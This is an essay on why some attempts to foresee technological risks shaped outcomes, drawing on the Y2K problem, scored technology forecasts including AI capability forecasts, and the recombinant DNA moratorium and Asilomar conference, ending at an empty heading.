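# Why some attempts to foresee a technology's risks changed outcomes and others did not

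## What technological foresight is and how to judge its influence

Technological foresight is an organized attempt to work out a technology's likely effects early enough to act on them. For example, biologists have paused their own experiments while they judged the dangers, legislatures have set up advisory offices, and governments have signed treaties against harms that lay mostly in the future. Some of these efforts changed later events. Others produced sound studies that nobody with power acted on, and a few changed policy even though they rested on mistaken fears.

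A forecast is narrower than foresight. It is a claim about what will happen, definite enough to check afterwards. Foresight may include forecasts, but it may also just lay out several possibilities and a response to each. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes anticipation in this looser sense, as exploring possibilities without making predictions. A technology assessment is a study of a technology's probable benefits and harms, written to inform a public decision. In 1972 the US Congress passed a law creating an Office of Technology Assessment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the act called for "competent, unbiased information concerning the physical, biological, economic, social, and political effects" of technologies, for members to weigh when they considered supporting or regulating one.

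### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, gave the best-known statement of the timing problem in foresight. A technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are hard to know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling). This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Control gets harder partly because people and institutions adjust their behavior to the technology. Groups with an interest in keeping the technology also form around it and obstruct change, according to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

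The year 2000 computer date problem, usually called Y2K, followed this course. From the 1960s programmers saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits, so that 1975 became 75. A program that takes 00 for 1900 gets ages, expiry dates and the order of records wrong. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes how Mary Bandar of Winona was invited to join an infant class in 1992, when she was 104, because a computer had her birth year as "88". A participant in Columbia Engineering's oral history recalled that two more characters per record would have been affordable quite early. By the time managers took the problem seriously, in the mid-1990s, two-digit years were in payroll systems, lifts and factory controls all over the world.

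Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they could cheaply change later, rather than try to predict better. He measured this by "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. Keeping this cost low favors small units, short lead times, low fixed costs and keeping several options open. Genus and Stirling list nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle among his examples of the opposite. A law or a set of research rules can apply the same idea through a revision procedure that tightens or relaxes the rules as evidence arrives.

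Some critics object that Collingridge's dilemma separates technology from society, and early development from late, too sharply, since designers and users do much to shape a technology between those stages. The essay *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* goes further and denies that it is a true dilemma. Genus and Stirling point out a gap that matters more for understanding why some warnings work, which is that Collingridge never explained how the people a technology affects could gain influence over decisions about it.

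### From warning to outcome

A warning changes the world only through a chain of other people. Someone gives the warning to a client, meaning the person or body that asked for the foresight or is expected to act on it. The client makes a decision. A lever, such as a grant condition, statute, budget, license or treaty, then makes that decision binding on the people whose conduct has to change. The outcome may then differ from what it would have been without the warning.

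The chain can break at any link, and most of the examples are from Y2K. Sometimes nobody gives the warning in time. Alan Greenspan wrote programs that stored years as two digits in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Thomas, he told Congress in 1998, when he was chairman of the Federal Reserve, that he and his colleagues had never imagined the programs would last more than a few years. A warning can also lack a client. In a May 1995 survey of 535 British organizations, 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15% of senior managers were.

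A client may listen and still decide nothing. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, said that in many cases Congress had sound analyses but lacked the political will to use them, according to the American Institute of Physics. A client may also make a decision but have no effective way to enforce it. Visa set its member banks a deadline for accepting cards that expired in 2000. Visa estimated that 1.3 million outlets worldwide still could not handle them a year after the deadline, and it turned to monthly fines.

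Even a strong means of influence does not guarantee the outcome. President Clinton directed the heads of federal agencies to give Y2K the highest priority, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), which audits the government for Congress. The Pentagon repaired its systems, but one faulty repair stopped all its processing of satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the turn of the year, Thomas reports.

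### Three ways to use an analysis

How a client uses an analysis also matters. In what researchers call instrumental use, the client bases a decision on it, as when a committee asks which of two safety standards works better and writes the answer into a bill. In conceptual use, the analysis changes how people think about a problem, as when legislators come to see a computer data bank as a matter of privacy rather than efficiency. In political use, someone quotes the findings to support a position they already hold.

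Whiteman (1985), in *The Fate of Policy Analysis in Congressional Decision Making*, likewise counted three types of use in congressional committees. Weiss (1989), in *Congressional committees as users of analysis*, interviewed committee staff and found that they used analysis mainly for political advantage, though they also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues. She saw little sign of rethinking, but allowed that it might happen elsewhere and reach Congress through informal channels.

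By contrast, researchers who studied childhood obesity policy report in the William T. Grant Foundation's *One More Take on the Conceptual Use of Research Evidence* that congressional policymakers routinely used evidence conceptually. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the obesity researchers counted any use that informed an understanding of problems, consequences and remedies. Weiss applied a much stricter test and looked for people who had come to see a problem differently.

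Political use makes a study's influence easy to overstate, because legislators can quote it in every debate without it changing anyone's mind. But it can still have an effect, since a partisan may use a good report to win over an undecided colleague.

### Accuracy, decisions and outcomes

Whether a warning was right is a separate question from whether it had influence. In the 1930s, for example, Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment, produced findings that came to determine the official limit for safe exposure, but the limit was wrong, as Genus and Stirling recount. Foresight can influence decisions, by leading a government, funder or firm to decide something it otherwise would not have. It can also influence outcomes, by changing what then happens in the world, for example by preventing a harm or a use.

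Judging either form of influence requires working out what would have happened without the foresight. For a decision, historians can often do this fairly well, because drafts, minutes and participants' memories show what the client had been about to do. For an outcome, they have to estimate events that never took place.

Success makes a warning's influence harder to estimate. If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, an observer sees the same outcome as after a false alarm. People are also more likely to remember cases in which something happened. In a study of the US Air Force's Y2K repairs, the National Academies noted how little analysis anyone had done after January 1, 2000. Many people had concluded from the lack of catastrophe that Y2K was a nonevent or a hoax. A list of famous warnings will therefore include too many that people ignored before a disaster, and too few successful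 warnings and false alarms.

### The Year 2000 problem as a test

Few warnings have influenced decisions as clearly as the one about Y2K. According to GAO, 21% of the critical systems in the 24 main US federal departments and agencies were ready for the date change in May 1997, and 99.9% were ready by December 1999. By 1997 most British audit firms had told clients that they would need proof of readiness to get their accounts approved. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that US organizations spent about $100 billion. The world spent perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion, a range that Thomas calls poorly evidenced.

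The warning also had support from corporations and governments that, as Phillimore and Davison (2002) observe in *A precautionary tale*, routinely oppose precaution on issues such as global warming. One likely reason for their support is that the organizations paying for the repairs were largely the ones that would have suffered the failures.

When the date arrived, computers produced hundreds of reported faults but no serious disruption. John Koskinen, who coordinated the work for the White House, said the calm showed that the repairs had succeeded (interview reproduced in USInfo, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). The calm alone shows very little, for the reason just given.

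Better evidence comes from engineers who set computer clocks forward before 2000, which is about as close as anyone can get to seeing what would have happened without repairs. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system let nobody in or out. In 1998 a Swedish utility tried it on a nuclear reactor, whose computers failed to recognize the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. Thomas, who collected these cases, had led Y2K consulting at Deloitte & Touche, so he had a stake in the answer, but the faults are specific. An executive at Bell Atlantic, a telephone company that spent close to $400 million on Y2K, told Nextgov (1999) that its tests also found serious problems.

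A second line of evidence comes from systems that were repaired badly or not at all. By mid-February 2000 the contractors who process claims for Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. GAO reported that most came from providers that had not upgraded their systems. These errors mostly resulted in returned paperwork. A grave failure occurred in Britain, where a laboratory program used in nine hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

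The main opposing case comes from Quiggin (2004), an Australian economist who had voiced his doubts in the press before January 2000. *The Y2K scare* argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, and that for most systems "fix on failure", the ordinary way of handling software bugs, would have been enough. Quiggin notes that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, yet neither suffered noticeably. Most of the 23 million small businesses in the United States also got through, although surveys had shown that many were unprepared.

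Defenders of the effort answer that late starters borrowed the work of early ones. Thomas says automated tools cut the cost of repair from $1 or $2 per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem adds that multinational companies fixed their plants abroad and that countries did more in the last two months of 1999 than observers realized. Italy spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, against $195 in the United States. (Telephone lines are a proxy for the number of digital systems, which nobody had counted.) This weakens the claim that Italy shows what would have happened without repairs. But the United States still spent twice as much per line for a similar result, even before counting its spending in earlier years. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't borrow too, if borrowing worked so well.

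His most interesting argument could have been made before 2000. The consultancy Gartner, which had done much to spread the alarm, estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, 10% on January 1, 2000 and 55% in the rest of that year. By that estimate, 2000 would bring roughly twice as many failures as 1999. But nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, which implied that there would be none in 2000 either. This inference is a little hasty, since organizations had been repairing systems for years by then, which partly explains why 1999 was calm. Still, in surveys taken before the date, more than 70% of companies said that they had already had Y2K faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them, so faults were common and mostly easy to fix.

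One of the most alarming Y2K forecasts had also proved far too high by then. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors built into machinery, would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower, but most of the money had already been spent. Quiggin attributes the continued spending to one-sided incentives. A manager who advised waiting risked blame and a lawsuit if anything broke, while one who overspent could claim that the spending had prevented failures.

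Quiggin accepts that a few critical systems needed repair in advance, and Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. The two camps still disagree about whether repairing ordinary systems beforehand cost less than fixing them after they broke. The clock tests cannot settle this, because they show that a system would fail but not how much the failure would have cost. Settling it would have required comparing the two costs, and the records are poor. Australia's official account of an effort that cost about 12 billion Australian dollars ran to 17 pages and did not attempt to weigh costs against benefits. On an international website for reporting faults, 32 countries listed none, although reliable news services had reported faults in many of them. On the available evidence, advance repair was worth it for reactors, weapons and hospital laboratories, but much of the remaining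 spending probably achieved little.

### Episodes for comparison

The influence of foresight is best judged by episode, meaning one warning or choice about one issue, because the same institution can succeed on one issue and fail on the next. The episodes below differ in who received the warning and what could make it binding.

| Episode | Date | Warning | Client | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | Joining genes from different organisms might create dangerous microbes | US National Institutes of Health | Grant conditions |
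| Polygraph report | 1983 | Lie detectors lack proven validity for screening employees | US House committee | Statute |
| ELSI program | 1988–1990 | Genetic information could expose people to discrimination | US science agencies and Congress | Set-aside (a fixed share of a science budget for studying consequences) |
| Computer networks and the internet | 1960s–1990s | Rules made for older media might not fit computer services | US regulators and Congress | Regulation and statute |
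| Ozone layer | 1974 | Gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone | National governments | Statute and treaty |
| Embryo research | 1984 | Research on human embryos needs a legal limit | UK government | Statute and license |

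## How accurate forecasts about technology have been

A warning is easiest to check when it came with a dated forecast. Researchers collect forecasts whose date has passed, throw out those too vague to judge, and compare the rest with what happened. The choices they make along the way can greatly change the measured success rate, which is one reason studies of old technology forecasts report rates from 14% to 76%.

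### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts given as probabilities. It is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts, where p is the probability given to an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and the worst possible score is 1.

Suppose someone makes five forecasts at 80% and three come true. Each of the three adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total, and each of the two misses adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 1.40, so the average is 0.28. Lower scores are better, so this forecaster did worse than someone who claimed to know nothing and said 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. Saying 60% every time would have scored 0.24.

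Five forecasts are weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Someone whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of getting three or fewer right out of five. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, since anyone can score well on rare events by always giving them a low probability. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with a baseline, such as always predicting that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue.

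Most old technology forecasts came without probabilities, and for those a researcher can only count the share that came true.

### The hundred innovations of 1967

The most studied list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. It named a hundred technical innovations as "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45% had an average rating of at least "Okay", the second-best grade, which was the threshold for counting a forecast as accurate.

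The correct forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellites that broadcast directly to homes. The worst-rated forecasts were of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and inexpensive defense against ballistic missiles. Albright sorted the hundred forecasts from 1967 into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computers and communications were right, against less than half in the other fields. He attributed the difference to computing and communications already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

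Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates in their list of a hundred forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected nearly all of the hundred to happen. His evidence is that the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities and gives them odds equivalent to somewhere between 17% and 83%, so the hundred must have been above 83%. Anyone who gave each of the hundred a 90% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than if they had given each a 50% chance.

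This reading is a little harsh, because the book's authors denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser also points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same hundred innovations, so there is no baseline for judging whether 45% is a good result or a poor one.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much higher figure. They searched publications from the 1990s for forecasts of military technology in 2020 and chose five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a war novel by an Army intelligence officer. They excluded statements that nobody could check, such as "growing role of information", which left 81 forecasts.

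Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army then rated the statements in fields they knew, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", giving 637 ratings. A forecast counted as entirely true if a system of that kind had passed its qualification tests, gone on sale or entered service, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright had found the same split.

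Kott and Perconti compare their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14% of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a forecast made 20 years ahead could be off by six years at most. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, however early it had arrived. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the results, and it suggests that people are much better at predicting that a technology will arrive than at predicting when.

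### Vague wording and lenient judges

Scoring a vaguely worded forecast is partly a matter of interpretation. Albright's experts disagreed most over forecasts such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which almost any new exercise class would fulfill. Kott and Perconti removed the vaguest statements, but their raters still had to guess what some forecasters meant.

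Lenient grading can matter even more. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right and 3% wrong, according to the blog Hinesight. The blogger Dan Luu, who graded several well-known futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. Some of that gap may come from grading different predictions, but forecasters who grade their own work have a reason to be generous.

Kott and Perconti's raters were judging other people's forecasts, which is better than judging their own. But they were still Army scientists judging whether Army-relevant technology had developed as hoped, and they could give partial credit. When the raters disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the raters they considered most knowledgeable. Some of the forecasts also look easy for the late 1990s, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided." The study has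 no baseline for how many of the 81 forecasts an ordinary officer would have guessed.

In other ways the method was too strict. Kott and Perconti deleted the forecasters' hedges, so "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made" became a flat assertion. They also pooled forecasters who contradicted each other. For example, one source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected no such guns on ground or air platforms, so one of them had to be wrong.

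The most serious limitation, as Kott and Perconti say themselves, is that they did not count the technologies that arrived but that none of the forecasters they studied had predicted. These omissions matter at least as much as false alarms to someone who wants to be warned of danger, because a list of forecasts could be 76% right and still leave out the most important weapon.

### Capability, hazard and use

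Most of this evidence concerns forecasts of whether and when a machine will be able to do something. A warning usually also depends on the claims that this capability will cause some physical harm and that people will use it in a particular way. A forecaster can be right about one of these three claims and wrong about the others.

Forecasts of how people will use a technology have been less accurate than forecasts of what it will be able to do. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technical changes themselves. Expertise in the relevant field made no difference to accuracy. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, reviews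 Kahn and Wiener's forecasts and observes that automated grocery and department stores had become feasible but people did not want them. Kott and Perconti avoided this problem by asking only whether a weapon was ready, because whether an army fields it depends on politics and war.

More recently, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a running log of news relevant to such predictions, pairs this one with an August 2026 report that AI had transformed radiologists' work without replacing them.

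There is no comparable body of scored forecasts for physical hazards. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The evidence is a handful of separate cases, with errors in both directions. Analysts greatly overestimated how many embedded chips would fail in 2000, and the feared hazards of recombinant DNA did not appear, but Kehoe's limit for lead exposure was too lax. Warnings that people heed, such as those about Y2K, are also hard to score. Overall, forecasters have done best on capability, especially in computing, and clearly worse on use. The data on hazards are not good enough to judge how accurate those forecasts have been.

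### Forecasts of AI

AI offers a newer test, because many people have given exact probabilities for questions about it with set dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and "superforecasters", who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

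Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Four questions covered language models' results on three tests, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the year in which an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. AI systems reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, giving 2.3% to something that then happens adds about 0.95 to the total, nearly the most that one outcome can add.

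The same people erred the other way on climate technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Physical technology had also fallen short of forecasts in Albright's and Kott and Perconti's studies.

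Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individually, they did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The tournament's organizers had also hoped to learn whose views of long-term risk to trust, but accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

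Forecasters did better on the AI Digest's survey of predictions for 2025. Its 421 respondents were mostly early-career people in AI who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened, and some of the results appear below.

| Kind | Question | Starting level | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
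| Capability | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Capability | SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Capability | Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Hazard | OpenAI rates its models a "high" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk | Medium | 30% likely | Yes |
| Use | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
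| Use | Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The capability forecasts were mostly close, and the forecasts of revenue and public concern were off by factors of two and three. The hazard question measures a company's judgment of its own models, not actual harm, so it is weak evidence. Epoch AI thinks respondents answered it wrongly because they doubted that a chatbot could give a novice much help in making a weapon.

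By 2026 AI was advancing faster than even specialists had forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, and its first report was *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In it, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. More than 1,000 published AI researchers had answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median date was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, according to *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), although formal validation could take several years.

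Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, also scores his own forecasts. In August 2025 he guessed that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel's guesses. AI reached 94% by September 2026.

Software showed the same pattern. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the longest task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert in April and May 2026 expected this figure to reach 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Cotra, who works at METR, describes her January forecast that the figure at 50% success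 would be 24 hours by December. By early March it was already about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

Todd and Cotra give the same explanation for their errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and nobody could tell whether it would stay fast or return to the older, slower trend. Each chose a figure based partly on the slower trend, but progress stayed fast. Computing was easy to forecast in 1967 because its trend was steady, but forecasts that rely on a past trend come out too low when progress speeds up.

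These mid-year checks will nearly always make forecasters look too cautious, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in May but cannot prove too high until December. This bias does not explain a gap of almost three decades on the Millennium problems, if the September solution holds up, but it is a reason to give more weight to results scored on the due date.

Some forecasters expected too much. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, AI takes over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped to write the scenario, estimated in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work to calculate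 that estimates based on test scores overstate the length of real tasks AI can handle, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. If he is right, people who extrapolate from tests may predict test scores well and still badly misjudge what the systems can do at work.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts, and on short-term questions they are about as good as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals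 still beat every individual program. Adding more programs made the AI team worse, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

Other comparisons point the same way, with some doubts about method. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a tie on the institute's own test, although the institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that forecasters are given the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, for many of the questions. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11, human and machine, 442 scored worse than that price and none reliably beat it, so a program could do well on the test largely by copying. Copying cannot explain the AI programs' results in the Metaculus Cup, an open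 contest in which they held first, fourth and fifth place on August 20, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

These contests cover events a few weeks or months away. Warnings about a new technology often look decades ahead, so no one will be able to score an AI system on forecasts of that length for a long time.

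## Scientists restricting their own research: recombinant DNA

In 1974, a group of biologists warned colleagues that some recombinant DNA experiments planned for the coming months might create dangerous microbes. They said nobody knew how likely this was and that everyone should hold off until someone had found out. Their warning was not a forecast that anyone could score, but their colleagues held off. Two years later, the main US funder of the work made safety rules based on the biologists' advice a condition of its grants. By 1979 it was relaxing those rules because the danger looked much smaller than the biologists had feared. The warning strongly influenced decisions even though it was mostly wrong.

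### The technique and the feared hazards

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often from different species. In 1972 biologists in California found an easy way to do this using a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. The enzyme EcoRI leaves a short single strand at each cut end. These "sticky" ends pair with any other end that EcoRI has cut, so a piece of animal DNA will stick to a piece of bacterial DNA, and a second enzyme seals the join. Biologists usually join the piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome, and put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. As the bacteria multiply, they copy the foreign gene. By October 1973 John Morrow, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had bacteria copying frog DNA, as Yi recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's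 Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025).

The worry had begun two years earlier, in June 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, described a planned experiment at a summer course. She intended to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and that the altered bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted other scientists and then postponed the experiment. Mertz made the hybrid molecules in 1972 and destroyed them without putting them into bacteria.

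There was little evidence that SV40 harmed people. Some batches of early polio vaccine had contained the virus, and the available data on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during most of the controversy. In January 1973 about 100 scientists reviewed the known viruses at the Asilomar conference center in California and found no proof that any of them caused human cancer.

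But EcoRI made it possible to join almost any DNA to any other, so the concern extended beyond one virus. Plasmids often carry antibiotic resistance genes, and a new plasmid might introduce resistance, or the ability to make a toxin, into bacteria that had never had it.

### The Berg letter and the moratorium

In June 1973 Boyer told a New Hampshire conference on nucleic acids that the Stanford and San Francisco groups had joined two resistance plasmids. Two younger researchers urged the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to hold a discussion of the dangers. The participants still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the problem, and the Academy asked Berg to lead it.

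Berg had given up his tumor virus experiment, but by then other scientists were asking for plasmids to do it, according to Time's 1977 article *Doomsday*. Yi argues that the pause on tumor viruses in Berg's laboratory also let Cohen and Boyer clone genes first, using other material. A general moratorium would at least keep careful scientists from losing out to less careful ones.

Berg's committee met in April 1974 and published its letter in *Science* on July 26. In it Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, made four recommendations:

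1. Scientists throughout the world should voluntarily defer two types of experiment. Type 1 was making plasmids that could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins. Type 2 was joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.
2. They should think carefully before joining any animal DNA to bacterial plasmids or viruses, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumor viruses.
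3. The director of NIH should set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.
4. Scientists should hold an international meeting early in 1975.

The eleven signers admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Their third recommendation mattered most for what came later because it asked the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, to act on the warning.

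The moratorium had no penalties. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, reports that scientists universally observed it, although many disliked it. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody was inspecting laboratories, but his claim is plausible because few laboratories could do the experiments, the list of deferred experiments was short, and everyone knew that a meeting would reconsider the moratorium within months. Some scientists also committed themselves publicly. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop his own type 1 work. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares such statements to promises, in which a person takes on a responsibility by announcing it before witnesses.

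### The meeting at Asilomar

The meeting took place at Asilomar on February 24–27, 1975. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from US institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The organizers invited people who were doing or planning the research, along with experts on its hazards. Four lawyers spoke. Reporters could attend everything if they agreed not to publish until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

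The scientists nearly failed to agree. A working group on plasmids proposed detailed restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked its members which of them had handled germs that could cause epidemics, and they admitted they had little experience. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the group's restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

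Two developments helped to produce an agreement, the first of them technical. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. This gave scientists a way to resume their work. One group designed a safer carrier virus that night.

The second was fear of outside control. On the third evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how the courts might hold scientists liable for accidents, and suggested that the secretary of labor could have the final say over their experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, likewise concludes that they accepted reform because they feared harsher rules from the government.

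The organizers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants argued over it until noon the next day. When Berg called for a vote on the whole statement, only four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the original letter.

### Matching containment to estimated risk

The main principle was that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. The final version, in Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, has four levels of containment and a list of experiments that nobody should yet do. In the table, a "carrier" is the plasmid or virus that takes the new DNA into a cell.

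| Level of risk | Example | Physical precautions | Bacteria and carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary ones |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray | Existing ones, until safer ones are available |
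| Moderate | Copying random pieces of mammal DNA in bacteria | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure kept low so that air flows inward | Ones that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested ones that grow only in the laboratory |
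| Deferred | Cloning genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous germs | None judged sufficient | None judged sufficient |

Cultures of more than 10 liters were also on the deferred list if they could make harmful products.

Many of these assignments were guesses. Fredrickson describes the ranking of experiments with animal DNA as arbitrary, and points out that the experiments the scientists most wanted to restrict were the ones that could have told them whether the danger was real. This was an example of the Collingridge dilemma. The organizers responded by starting with strict rules and planning to revise them. They called the risk levels interim, to be raised or lowered with experience, and recommended yearly meetings to reassess them.

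The organizers had no comparable answer on enforcement. Their draft included a section on compliance, but the participants never discussed it, and the organizers left it out of the final statement. They put a possible monitoring scheme in an appendix to their report to the Academy.

### Questions left off the agenda

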